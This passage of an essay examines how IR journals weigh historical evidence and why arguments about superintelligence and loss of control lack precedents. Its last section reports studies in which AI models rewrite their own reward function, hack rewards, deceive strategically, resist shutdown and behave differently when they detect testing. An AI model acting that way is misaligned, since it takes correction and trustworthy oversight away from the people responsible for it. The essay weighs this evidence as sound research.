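# Evidence standards in international relations peer review and technologies without precedent

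## How does a historical case support a claim about world politics?

International relations (IR) is the academic study of how states and other actors deal with one another, including through war, trade and cooperation. Security studies is its branch on war and peace. Scholars in the field publish much of their work in peer-reviewed journals, where other specialists judge a manuscript before publication.

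The author sends the manuscript to the journal's editors. They may reject it themselves (a desk rejection) or send it to referees, outside scholars who usually assess it without knowing the author's name. After reading the reports, the editors accept the manuscript, reject it or ask for a revision. At *International Security*, a leading journal of security studies, this anonymous review usually takes two to three months, and sometimes longer if the editors want changes.

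Referees want to know what a claim rests on. In IR, it usually rests on a past war or crisis that the author has studied closely, a dataset covering many of them, or a hypothesis that the author has checked against either. Authors who write about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly all important domains, have no such past events to cite. How much this matters depends on what a past event can contribute to a general claim. The old claim that declining powers start preventive wars illustrates the logic.

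### From a claim to something a researcher can look for

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to grow weaker relative to a rival and would rather fight now than later. The political scientist Jack Levy argues that the primary issue in such wars is power, and that the particular quarrel between the two sides is secondary. Theorists explain the danger with the commitment problem. The rising state can promise to leave the declining one alone, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is stronger, so the declining state may see no bargain worth making.

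In its bare form the claim is a hypothesis, a conjecture that two things are related. It becomes a theory, according to Van Evera (1997), in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, once the author adds an explanation of how the cause produces the effect. He wants authors to be able to draw that explanation as a row of arrows:

relative decline → leaders expect a later war to go worse → leaders prefer war now → war

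Each arrow is a separate hypothesis, and so is each link that skips a step, such as the one from decline directly to the preference for war. A chain with three arrows therefore contains six testable hypotheses, and Van Evera advises testing all of them if time permits.

Testing starts from a claim's observable implications, which are the things a researcher should find in the record if the claim is true. Van Evera takes his examples from the theory that decline causes war. If the theory holds in general, states in relative decline should launch more than their share of wars. If it explains Japan's decision to go to war in 1941, the records should show Japanese decision makers citing a closing window of opportunity as a reason. He rules out predictions that merely repeat the theory, such as "decline will be seen to cause war", because they give the researcher nothing to look up. King, Keohane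 and Verba (1994), in *Designing Social Inquiry*, a widely taught methods book, recommend listing every implication one can think of, including those of no interest in themselves. A theory of preventive war might have implications for the timing of arms budgets, or for the kind of concession a declining state turns down.

A historical case is a past event or period that a researcher studies in detail to support or test a general claim. *Case Studies and Theory Development in the Social Sciences* (George and Bennett 2005, quoted in Gerring's book on case studies) defines it as "an instance of a class of events". The researcher chooses the class. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 can be a case of deterrence, crisis management or negotiation, and the choice affects which documents the researcher consults.

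A dataset, by contrast, holds the same few facts about many instances, so a researcher can check statistically whether decline and war tend to occur together. Many studies combine datasets with case studies. Lisa Martin analyzed 99 attempts at economic sanctions since the Second World War, found that the statistics did not settle some questions of cause and effect, and added six detailed case studies. King and his co-authors praise her book because they think the same logic of inference applies to both methods. Van Evera agrees that both are legitimate but expects case studies to provide stronger tests of most theories of war. He observes that historians know a few wars in great depth, but that the record is much poorer beyond the best-documented fifteen or twenty.

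### Choosing the cases

Suppose a researcher claims that fear of decline leads to war, and studies Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 because both cases ended in war. Leaders in both countries feared decline, but the researcher has left out the declining powers that kept the peace, which could be evidence against the claim. King and colleagues single out this mistake of explaining the outbreak of war "with studies only of wars". They argue that a researcher learns nothing about what causes an outcome without also looking at cases that turned out differently.

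They also describe a milder form of the problem, in which the outcomes vary but the researcher sees only part of the range. If each accounting course a business student takes adds about $10,000 to the starting salary, a student who surveys only graduates earning $100,000 or more will estimate the gain at about $5,000. The survey leaves out the lower-paid graduates whose salaries would have shown the full effect. The same problem affects research on deterrence, the use of threats to keep an opponent from acting. Scholars have often studied acute crises, and a crisis becomes acute only where deterrence has not already worked.

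The claim about preventive war looks weaker in studies that start from cases of decline and then see what followed. Joseph Parent and Paul MacDonald collected 16 cases of relative decline since 1870 and concluded that aggressive responses were the exception. Defense One (2018) pointed out that Britain is the declining power in six of those cases and Germany is the rising power in eight. Britain may have been unusually skilled at managing its decline, and cases that rely so heavily on two countries are weaker evidence than 16 unrelated cases would be. They still count against the claim that declining powers generally start wars.

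Historical cases may better support a narrower claim. *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous* (Lee, 2006) examines twelve shifts of power among the great powers between 1860 and 1945, some peaceful and some leading to war. Lee argues that the outcome depended on the declining state's military strategy. War was likely if that state planned to win by maneuver, and unlikely if it expected a contest of attrition, in which each side wears the other down.

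Lee's argument adds a scope condition to the theory, a stated limit on the times, places or actors to which it applies. In Van Evera's example, sunshine makes grass grow only if some rain also falls. He thinks scope conditions matter because governments get into trouble when they apply sound theories in the wrong circumstances. Appeasement made Germany more aggressive in 1938 and 1939, but a firm stand provokes some other opponents. George and Bennett warn that a researcher can rescue almost any theory by narrowing its scope whenever a case contradicts it. Van Evera is less worried, because a narrowed theory is still supported by every test it passed within its remaining scope.

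He also criticizes the rule against choosing cases by their outcome more sharply than the other sources here, and lists it among "methodology myths". He argues that a researcher may study only wars if the normal peacetime situation is well enough known to serve as the comparison, if conditions changed a great deal within the case, or if the documents are rich enough to show how one step led to the next. George and Bennett likewise defend single cases and sets of cases with the same outcome, provided the cases are hard tests for the theory.

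Much of the disagreement over historical cases comes from confusing whether a cause operated in one case with how often it produces the same result. German files from 1914 may show that fear of decline moved the men who chose war. To learn how often such fear ends in war, a researcher also needs to study cases of peaceful decline.

Once the cases are chosen, the researcher has to treat them alike. Political scientists wrote a great many case studies after the Second World War, but each author followed his own interests and the results did not add up. James Rosenau complained in 1968 that studies of foreign policy lacked "scientific consciousness". Alexander George's answer, in a chapter of 1979 that he and Bennett later expanded, was structured, focused comparison. The comparison is structured because the researcher writes a set of general questions and puts the same ones to every case. It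 is focused because the researcher deals only with the aspects of each case that bear on the theory. For declining powers the questions might run as follows:

- Did the leaders believe that their state was losing ground, and to whom?
- How soon did they expect the balance to turn against them?
- What did they think a war now would achieve that a later one would not?
- Which alternatives, such as an alliance or a concession, did they consider?

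A researcher who asks questions about Japan in 1941 must ask the same questions about peaceful Britain. George also hoped to discourage decision makers from relying on a single historical analogy in a new crisis.

### Following the steps inside one case

Comparison can show that decline and war occur together, but not that one led to the other, since a third factor, such as an expansionist ideology, might explain the war by itself. Process tracing checks, step by step within one case, whether the cause led to the outcome in the way the theory predicts. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, teaches the method with a Sherlock Holmes story in which the suspects stand for hypotheses and the clues for evidence. In the Japanese case, a researcher would establish whether the country's position was worsening, whether its leaders noticed, whether they argued that this made war necessary,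 and whether all this came before the decision.

Most of the clues are documents, which can mislead. George and Bennett tell researchers to ask who is speaking to whom, for what purpose and in what circumstances. Some archival sources on Lyndon Johnson's July 1965 decision to send large ground forces to Vietnam suggest that he carefully gathered every point of view. But Larry Berman concluded that Johnson had already made up his mind and was consulting people to build consensus. Similarly, a Japanese minister who spoke of a closing window might have wanted the war for other reasons and used the argument to win over his colleagues.

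Such judgments are hard to check. George and Bennett concede that readers cannot easily assess the explanation of a case unless they know something about it independently, and that reviewers often lack that knowledge. They suggest that a critical reader should still ask whether the author has imposed a favorite theory on the events, whether the findings fit another theory that the author overlooked, and whether the case was an easy or a tough test.

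### Four tests, and what they do to a belief

Van Evera grades a prediction by its certainty and its uniqueness. A prediction is certain to the extent that the evidence must turn up if the theory is true, and unique to the extent that no other known theory predicts the same evidence. Combining the two gives four kinds of test, which he explains with examples from criminal cases.

In a hoop test the prediction is certain but not unique. If the accused was not in the state on the day of the murder, he is innocent, but his presence there proves little. In a smoking-gun test the prediction is unique but not certain. A suspect seen holding a smoking gun moments after the shot is almost surely guilty, but a suspect nobody saw with a gun may still have fired it. Film from a bank's security camera gives a doubly decisive test, because it can convict or clear. Most evidence is neither certain nor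 unique, and Van Evera calls it a straw in the wind. The table applies the four tests to the claim that fear of decline led Japan to war in 1941.

| Test | Passing it | Failing it | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | Helps a little | Sinks the claim | Japan's leaders believed that their position was getting worse |
| Smoking gun | Helps a lot | Hurts a little | A private record shows leaders choosing war because waiting would make it unwinnable |
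| Doubly decisive | Helps a lot | Sinks the claim | A complete, candid record of every deliberation gives fear of decline as the reason |
| Straw in the wind | Helps a little | Hurts a little | Newspapers that year often wrote about national decline |

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts numbers on these verdicts. Write H for the claim and E for the evidence. Then

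P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

Suppose a researcher starts with a belief of 0.30 that fear of decline led Japan to war. In the hoop test, the evidence is 95% likely to turn up if the claim is true and 50% likely if it is false, since governments that go to war for other reasons often worry about decline too. If the evidence turns up, the belief rises to (0.95 × 0.30) ÷ (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.70), or 0.285 ÷ 0.635, which is about 0.45. If it does not, the same formula with the chances of *not* finding it, 5% and 50%, gives 0.015 ÷ 0.365, or about 0.04.

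For the smoking-gun test, we assume the evidence is 30% likely if the claim is true and 3% likely if it is false. The first figure is only 30% because few officials write down such a frank reason and few such papers survive.

| Test, starting from 0.30 | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief after passing | Belief after failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.04 |
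| Smoking gun | 30% | 3% | 0.81 | 0.24 |

The hoop test changes belief in a claim most when the claim fails, and the smoking-gun test when it passes. The size of the change depends on how likely the evidence is if the claim is true, relative to how likely it is if the claim is false. A frank document is unlikely even if the claim is true, but it is ten times less likely if the claim is false. Passing both tests would raise the belief from 0.30 to about 0.89, provided that the two pieces of evidence are independent of each other both when the claim is true and when it is false. Collier reports a similar point from Bennett, that a single doubly decisive test is rare in social science but several weaker tests together can come close to one.

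The result of the arithmetic is only as reliable as the percentages, and historians argue about those more than about the documents. On December 8, 1912, Kaiser Wilhelm II held a bellicose meeting with his military leaders, which scholars uncovered only in the 1960s. One school of historians took it as a smoking gun, proof that the German elite was plotting a major war. Critics answered that the Kaiser often vented by saying things he did not mean. If they are right, such talk was likely whether or not there was a plot, so the meeting is only a straw in the wind, or weak evidence of one.

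Some historians blame the Spanish-American War of 1898 on a conspiracy of American leaders who wanted the Philippines, but the leaders' diaries and letters never mention one. Skeptics regard that silence as a failed hoop test, because they would expect a real conspiracy to appear in those papers. Believers reply that good conspirators leave no records. The two sides disagree about how likely the papers would be to mention a conspiracy if there had been one.

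Researchers can also dispute the starting belief. A colleague who began at 0.10 instead of 0.30 would reach only 0.53 after seeing the same smoking gun. George and Bennett report that defenders of the Bayesian approach expect such differences to disappear as evidence accumulates, which is a reasonable hope where evidence keeps arriving.

### What the method presupposes

All of these procedures need at least one instance of the cause or of the outcome. A researcher can check whether war followed a past decline, or whether decline came before a past war. One instance can be enough. King and colleagues use the extinction of the dinosaurs as an example of an event that belongs to no large class. The hypothesis that a meteorite caused it still had observable implications: a layer of iridium, an element common in meteorites and rare on Earth, in sediment 65 million years old, and a crater somewhere.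 Geologists could look for both because the extinction had happened and had left traces.

King and his co-authors also allow evidence from neighboring subjects. They suggest that the behavior of competing firms can lend some support to deterrence theory, because the economics of such firms shares its assumptions. They add that carrying conclusions from one domain to another leaves uncertainty. The percentages in a Bayesian calculation also have to rest on past experience of some kind. To say that half of all governments going to war for reasons other than fear of decline would still fear it, a scholar has to know something about such governments.

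Researchers using this method also need a reason to think that the next instance will resemble the last. King and his co-authors call the strict form of this assumption unit homogeneity, which means that two cases with the same value of the cause have the same expected outcome. They also accept a weaker form, in which the cause makes the same difference in both cases even if the starting points differ. Flicking a light switch twice in the same room comes close to meeting the strict form, but wars and revolutions hardly ever do. Researchers generally cannot test the assumption, so they have to state it and argue for it. A historical analogy is the inference that what held in one past situation will hold in a new one because the two are alike in relevant ways. It depends on the same assumption but uses only one past case. King and his co-authors therefore prefer a comparison with many cases,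 even imperfect ones, to one close parallel.

All twelve power shifts in Lee's study occurred before the end of 1945, so none was between two nuclear-armed states. A scholar who wants to apply his finding to the United States and China has to explain why the link between decline and war would still hold when both states have nuclear weapons, and that explanation has to come from outside the twelve cases.

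## What do international relations journals ask for, and what do they publish?

Methods books explain how to build an argument from historical cases, but journal editors and referees may ask for more than this, or less. The best public evidence of what editors and referees want is the journals' instructions to authors and the articles the journals publish.

### The written rules

The editors of International Security judge manuscripts by subject, relevance to policy, readability and respect for scholarly standards of evidence and argument. According to their 1991 guide for contributors, meeting those standards means stating the limits and conditions of an argument, documenting facts, answering legitimate counterarguments, and explaining tests and evidence fully enough for readers to tell whether the author chose and used them fairly. The editors do not require a particular kind of evidence.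 For advice on method, they recommend George's chapter on structured, focused comparison, as well as philosophers of science such as Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn. They add that a surprising number of submissions lean toward polemic. Few manuscripts fail because of their subject alone, and more fail because they would teach readers nothing important even if everything in them were true.

International Security's *Submission Guidelines*, which are more recent, divide articles into four categories: policy, theory, history and technology. Theory articles may "propose, test, refine, or apply" a theory, so an article that only proposes one is eligible. Every year the editors reject many short, undocumented papers of opinion and advocacy. They also prefer articles that people will still read with interest in a decade, a hard standard for articles about AI to meet.

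Security Studies' *Guidelines for Contributors* invite articles that "develop, test, and debate theories of international security". Articles may be theoretical, empirical or both, and may discuss policy implications, but the editors do not want work that is mainly about policy. They also exclude studies that do not emphasize the causes and consequences of war or the conditions of peace. A manuscript on whether a race to build superintelligence makes preventive war more likely would fit the journal's scope, but one proposing rules for AI companies probably would not, however much evidence it contained. The editors receive around 300 manuscripts a year and publish 20 to 25, or about 7.5%. They reject a significant proportion without sending them to referees, so many authors receive no referee comments on their evidence.

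The *American Political Science Review* (APSR), the leading general journal of political science, is the most explicit about evidence. Under its *Peer Review Policy*, the editors desk-reject papers that do not explain their research design and methods. They also desk-reject papers they expect to fail in review, for reasons that include a lack of evidence for the claims and an inappropriate research design. A paper that reaches the referees generally needs strong support from all or nearly all of them, so one or two who find the evidence too weak may be enough to block publication.

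Other journals take a wider range of work. The *European Journal of International Security* describes its remit as "explicitly pluralistic" in its *Aims and Scope* and lists technology among its subjects. Submissions may offer an original analysis of a policy issue, new data or a development of theory, so new data are not required. *International Theory* specializes in theoretical work. The *Review of International Studies* has links to the English School, a tradition that studies states as members of a society with shared rules and relies more on history and interpretation than on hypothesis tests.

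None of these rules requires a paper to include a historical case, a dataset or a tested hypothesis. The editors expect authors to support their claims and explain how they did so. A formal model or a careful theoretical argument could meet most of the written requirements, even on a subject such as loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their intentions.

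Editors have also published arguments about events that had not happened. In *Scholarly Research & Policy Relevance*, Lynn-Jones draws on more than twenty years of reading manuscripts submitted to *International Security*. In its first five years, from 1976, the journal published mostly policy advocacy, often with little or no documentation. Longer research articles by academics became more common in the 1980s. Lynn-Jones regards some of these as models, including John Mearsheimer's 1982 article on why the Soviet Union could not quickly win a hypothetical war in Central Europe. As the Soviet Union weakened and broke up, the journal published several articles that used IR theory to predict the main features of the post-Cold War world.

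So the editors did not require the event itself to have a precedent. But Mearsheimer was writing about a conventional invasion, and there have been many of those. Predictions of the post-Cold War order could likewise be based on theories about great powers and democracies that scholars had already compared with a long historical record.

### What the leading journals printed

The Teaching, Research, and International Policy (TRIP) project has classified the articles that twelve leading journals published from 1980 to 2018. Eight of the journals specialize in IR, including International Security and Security Studies. The other four, including APSR, cover all of political science, and TRIP counts only their IR articles.

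*Journal Article Database Codebook* (Maliniak, Peterson and colleagues, 2020) lists eight labels for an article's method: quantitative, qualitative, formal modeling, experimental, counterfactual, policy analysis, descriptive and "analytic/non-formal conceptual". Coders can give an article more than one. The conceptual label is for articles that develop ideas about IR without significant empirical evidence or a formal model. Many arguments about superintelligence would probably receive it.

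*International Relations in the US Academy* (Maliniak, Oakes and colleagues, 2011) used an earlier version of the data, with 2,806 articles from 1980 to 2007. At the start of the period, the largest group was descriptive articles, which reported on trends or events without testing a hypothesis. Qualitative work, mainly case studies, became the largest group in 1983 and remained so in all but one year until 2002, when statistical work overtook it. By 2006, 53% of articles used quantitative methods and 29% used qualitative ones.

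Formal modeling, in which an author deduces conclusions mathematically from assumptions about what the actors want and know, did not show the same growth. It appeared in 13% of articles over the whole period, and in the security journals it fell from a peak of 21% in 1987 to 7% in 2000. Although a minority of authors use it, it is one established way to write about an event without precedent, because a modeler does not need a past instance of the outcome.

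Maliniak and his co-authors observe that articles with a theory but no supporting evidence became less common over the period, as did articles with evidence but no theory. They also classified 90% of the articles published in 2006 as positivist, up from 58% in 1980. Positivists hold, roughly, that scholars can explain world politics by testing general claims against observation. Critics such as Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt think the emphasis on testing leads scholars to neglect theory.

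Journals differ widely, which the averages do not show. In the table, the figures for the first two journals cover their first volumes through 2007, and those for APSR start in 2002.

| Journal | Qualitative articles | Conceptual articles |
|---|---|---|
| Security Studies (from 1991) | 63% | 23% |
| European Journal of International Relations (from 1995) | 48% | 41% |
| APSR (IR articles only, from 2002) | 25% | 29% |

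The APSR figures are surprising for a journal whose editors may reject a paper for lack of evidence. Another 32% of its IR articles used formal models. The editors had tried to broaden the range of methods in those years, and the current rules came later. The sample is also small because the study covered only half of each year's issues.

In a later study, *Is Multi-Method Research More Convincing Than Single-Method Research?*, Peez analyzed 9,033 articles from 1980 to 2018, nearly the whole database. To compare empirical articles with one another, he removed 1,304 that were either purely conceptual or about methodology. Purely conceptual work therefore made up at most 14% of what these journals published, so a paper without cases or data was unusual but not unknown. In International Security, 28% of the articles were descriptive, and these did not test a hypothesis either.

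Only 372 articles (4.1%) combined case studies with statistics, so referees did not generally require both. The share rose from 2.4% in 1980–2000 to 4.5% in 2001–2013 and 7.5% in 2014–2018. *World Politics* had the highest share, at about one article in ten. The combination was more common in research on civil wars, elections and other domestic matters than in research on interstate war or the balance of power. Another 3.0% of articles paired statistics with a formal model, and fewer than 1% used three or more methods.

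### American and European practice

Scholars often contrast a quantitative American style with a more theoretical and interpretive European one. *Methods*, a reference entry, traces the disagreement behind this contrast from the 1960s dispute between "classical" and "scientific" approaches, through the 1990s dispute between positivists and their critics, to the critical research methods that have emerged since 2000.

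TRIP's counts partly support the contrast. The *European Journal of International Relations* had the high share of conceptual work shown in the table, while about two-thirds of the articles in the American *International Studies Quarterly* in 2005 and 2006 were quantitative. But the *Journal of Peace Research*, edited in Oslo, is known for quantitative work, and Harvard's *International Security* for qualitative work. A journal's own record is therefore a better guide to where to send a manuscript than the continent it comes from.

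The database is also weighted toward American journals. Eight of the twelve have American publishers, and all twelve appear in English. It omits the *Review of International Studies*, *International Theory* and *Millennium*, a journal of critical work, so the counts exclude some of the journals where a conceptual argument might have the best chance of publication.

Outside the United States and Europe, the gap can be even wider. *‘Mind the Gap’* compared 955 articles from 2009 to 2019 in two Brazilian IR journals and two leading American ones, *International Organization* and *World Politics*. Authors in the Brazilian journals rarely used quantitative methods, and most did not mention their method. *Disciplinary Divides and Convergences* (Aydın and Dizdaroğlu 2026) also reports lasting divides, based on a 2022–2023 TRIP survey of 979 scholars in the United States and 176 in Turkey. "The standards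 of IR" are therefore largely those of a group of prestigious English-language journals, but they still matter to scholars elsewhere because those journals are among the most influential in the field.

### Newer counts

TRIP's article data end in 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released. More recent counts cover political science as a whole but do not separate out IR. *The Credibility Revolution in Political Science* (Torreblanca, Dinneen and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 91,632 articles published in 156 journals between 2003 and 2023, to find out how far political scientists had adopted a stricter view of what counts as causal evidence.

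On the stricter view, a researcher should rely on something that assigns a cause to some people or places and not to others, more or less at random. Experimenters can do this by drawing lots. Other researchers look for a cutoff, such as the vote share needed to win an election, and compare cases just above and just below it, which should otherwise be alike. Torreblanca and her co-authors call such studies design-based. In model-based studies, the causal claim depends mainly on the assumptions of a statistical model. Among quantitative studies that aimed to explain something, the design-based share rose from 15% in 2003 to 40% in 2023, while the model-based share fell from 57% to 39%. The change was concentrated in the top journals.

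This trend makes things harder for anyone writing about a unique event. Critics of the movement complain that it pushes aside large historical processes, such as democratization and state formation, because researchers cannot find anything close to random assignment in them. A transition to superintelligence would pose the same difficulty, and it has not happened. Torreblanca and colleagues measured how authors justify their claims in print, and many authors still use other approaches. They do not claim that design-based findings are more often correct.

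The growth also came largely from survey experiments, which can deal with imaginary events. In 2023, they made up 44% of the design-based studies, or about 18% of all explanatory quantitative studies. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a text, often a short invented scenario, and compare their answers. *The hypothetical science*, a post on the IR blog Duck of Minerva, expressed concern about the growing dominance of such experiments. Political science journals thus publish a good deal of evidence about hypothetical situations, but it shows how people respond to a description of an event. Researchers need other evidence to learn whether the event would occur or how it would unfold.

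### Which designs persuade political scientists?

An author with no historical case might try to compensate with other material if referees believed that more kinds of evidence always make a stronger argument. Peez describes in detail an experiment by Alejandro Avenburg, John Gerring and Jason Seawright on how political scientists judge such combinations. They showed participants both general descriptions of research designs and examples of actual articles. Some of the studies relied on qualitative evidence, some on quantitative and some on both.

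When participants read only the general descriptions, they found the mixed design more convincing than the quantitative one and about as convincing as the qualitative one. They then judged actual studies on external validity (how far a finding holds outside the cases or setting studied) and internal validity (how well a study supports its causal claim for the cases it examines). The mixed studies again did better than the quantitative ones and about as well as the qualitative ones on external validity, but they did no better than either on internal validity. Avenburg and his co-authors concluded that adding quantitative evidence to a qualitative study does not make it more persuasive and may even make it less so.

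Citations follow a similar pattern. Peez estimates that, other things being equal, a mixed article receives about 83% as many citations as a purely quantitative one, and a qualitative article about 79%. The differences were no longer statistically significant among articles from 2009 to 2018. Citations are a rough measure of persuasion, since scholars also cite work to attack it. Peez suggests that an article may be too short to use two methods well, and he advises editors and reviewers to be more hesitant to request an additional method.

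These findings suggest that an author does not have to offer every kind of evidence. They are much less informative about an author who has none of the usual kinds, because the experiment compared studies that all contained qualitative or quantitative evidence. It did not show how political scientists would have rated a purely conceptual argument. Filling in a survey is also easier than refereeing, which requires recommending whether a journal should publish the work.

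### What the published record cannot reveal about referees

Published articles have passed review, so they are an uncertain guide to what referees reject. In TRIP's 2008 survey of American IR scholars, 68% described their work as primarily qualitative and only 23% as primarily quantitative, almost the reverse of the mix in the leading journals. Maliniak and colleagues see this as an apparent strong bias against qualitative work. But qualitative scholars may publish more of their work in books. In 2013, Sharman and Weaver reported that 500 IR books from leading presses were much less quantitative than the articles in leading journals.

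The same uncertainty affects conceptual work. Suppose a journal receives 300 manuscripts in a year and publishes 20, of which three are purely conceptual. If 45 of the submissions were conceptual, the editors accepted one in 15 of them, the same rate as for everything else. If 150 were conceptual, they accepted only one in 50, against about one in nine of the others. The published volume would look the same in both cases. Some authors may also not submit because they expect rejection, so even the journal's own records would understate how much the standard discourages them.

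Practice can also be stricter than the written rules suggest. *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) examined about 100,000 political science articles from 2010 to 2024. Among those that used statistics, fewer than 2% had abstracts reporting only null findings, meaning the researchers did not detect the effect they were looking for. More than 90% highlighted a statistically significant result. Referees and editors may contribute to this pattern, and so may researchers who never write up their null results, but the published articles do not show how much each group contributes.

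Referee reports would be the most direct evidence of what journals ask for, but journals generally keep them confidential. International Security conceals referees' names from authors, and its editors pass on a report only if they think the author will find it useful. Some reports on social science papers are available, however. Stephen (2021), in *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing*, analyzed 1,430 referee comments on 40 papers that had appeared first as preprints and later in journals. The referees paid about equal attention to theory, method and writing. The papers changed only modestly between the two versions, and two-thirds of their citations stayed the same. The sample was not specific to IR, and because every paper in it was eventually published, it cannot show which objections lead to rejection.

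The problem is the same for manuscripts on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Refereed articles on advanced AI exist, but they are the ones that referees accepted. To find out whether others were rejected for lacking a historical case, a researcher would need the referee reports, or accounts from editors and rejected authors. The researcher would need the manuscripts just as much, because a referee who complains that a paper has no cases may also have found its argument weak.

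## Why do arguments about superintelligence and loss of control fall short of these standards?

Even without the referee reports, a reader can check the argument about superintelligence against the methods that political scientists recommend. The reader first has to define the terms, because writers use each one to mean several things.

### What the terms mean

Some definitions of AGI require more or less than matching people across most cognitive tasks. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which arguably includes physical labor. The *International AI Safety Report*, written by experts nominated by 30 governments and several international bodies, counts only cognitive tasks. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) sort such definitions by the work at which AI has to match people: research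 on AI itself, science in general, all cognitive work, or all work including physical work. They think AI may reach these milestones in roughly that order. Analysts who agree on the facts could therefore disagree for years about whether AGI has arrived.

Negele and colleagues found fewer definitions of superintelligence than of AGI, and vaguer ones, although some AI companies name it as their goal.

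Definitions of loss of control differ as well. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as people losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* adds that there must be no clear path to regaining control, so a lapse that engineers repair the next day could count under the European definition but not under this one. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses a much broader definition, which ties control to setting and achieving goals. Under that definition, people can lose some control to systems far below superintelligence, and the potential for that has long existed.

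*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares many definitions of loss of control and concludes that they differ too much to yield a common one. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date". Some writers mean a single event in which a system escapes, while others mean a gradual process in which people hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back.

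### The argument in four premises

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, put the argument to IR scholars in a strong form. It concerns systems that actively resist correction, and a skeptic can accept or reject each of its premises separately:

1. AI systems will surpass people in the domains that matter to states, such as scientific research, weapons design, hacking and persuasion.
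2. They may pursue aims that nobody intended.
3. People may be unable to correct them or shut them down.
4. The effects will be large enough to change world politics.

AI systems might develop unintended aims because of how developers train them. Developers reward behavior that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find other ways to earn the reward. Developers can see what a system does but mostly not why, and many goals can produce the same good behavior in training, so a system with the wrong goal might behave well until its circumstances change. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being shut down, so the system would have a reason to resist correction. Rendall and colleagues add that a race between the United States and China would leave less time to find such faults. The system need not be conscious or hostile. Rendall and colleagues quote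 Stephen Hawking's comparison with someone who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant and bears the ants no malice.

Since each premise adds a condition, the conclusion is less certain than any one of them. Suppose a scholar gives each premise a 70% chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all four are true is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. Evidence that raised the capability premise to 95% would raise that chance only to about 33%. This matters because the evidence is much better for some premises than for others.

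### What researchers can observe in late 2026

The best evidence concerns capability. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, times how long people need for various software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. According to Negele and colleagues, that length has doubled about every seven months, and METR found similar trends in mathematics and several other fields. In late 2025, Negele and colleagues calculated that AI systems would manage month-long software tasks by 2031 if the trend continued. Leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

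Most of these tests involve clear instructions and results that are easy to check. Governments also need to judge an adversary's resolve or hold an alliance together, and researchers have no comparable way to measure either ability. No one has yet observed a system that surpasses people in all the domains that matter to states.

Researchers have also seen AI systems act on aims that nobody intended. In one experiment, models that had practiced on tasks with increasingly obvious loopholes went on to rewrite their own reward function without being trained to. They did this in fewer than 1% of trials, but further training did not eliminate it. Rendall and colleagues also see evidence outside such experiments that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. They cite reports by METR and OpenAI on a 2026 hacking incident involving AI agents, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts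 AI models, as well as an incident report from Britain's AI Security Institute.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. Three of the authors independently judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold in real use (external validity). They rated six properties "weakly plausible", including strategic deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) and self-preservation. The label describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. No study earned the top grade for external validity. In a test of 16 models, for example, some acted to avoid being shut down, but the scenario left them no harmless way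 to protect their goal.

The review has its own weaknesses. Its two lead authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023. Uuk and colleagues favored influential studies, which are more likely to report striking results, and covered only models released up to mid-2025. Their rating of situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) as "weakly implausible" already looks dated. Rendall and colleagues cite evidence, including OpenAI's 2026 documentation for its GPT-6 Astra model, that leading systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behavior.

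No experiment has shown that a far more capable system would hold on to an unintended aim and seek power to achieve it. To argue that it would, many authors rely on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as resources and survival. Mathematicians have proved that, for a certain class of agents, keeping a range of options open is optimal under most reward functions. But Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither such theorems nor the leading informal arguments establish a version of instrumental convergence strong enough to support the conclusion.

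AI experts were divided on this premise before most of the recent evidence appeared. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, with a response rate of 10%. About half expected self-preservation drives to emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, while 37% thought future systems would be tools without goals of their own. Most respondents knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence.

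There is even less evidence about whether correction may fail. Uuk and colleagues found two studies of autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep the copies running, and their results conflicted. Neither showed a model acquiring resources and evading detection without human help. Safeguards failed in the incidents of 2026, but people were still able to investigate afterwards. Rendall and colleagues argue that people trying to control a hostile superintelligence would be like small children trying to control an adult. This is a reasonable inference, but it is based on the definition of superintelligence rather than on observation.

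Researchers can observe that governments already treat AI as strategic. The United States, for instance, restricts exports of advanced chips to China. This shows what officials believe about AI's importance, but they could be wrong. Economists disagree widely about how much AI will increase growth. Negele and colleagues contrast Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add 1.1% to 1.6% to output over ten years with forecasts of growth well above 10% a year, which would more than double the economy in the same period. They also note that few weapons have quickly transformed the military balance. No one has yet seen a contest in which one state has superintelligence and its rival does not.

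### Nothing to trace and little to compare

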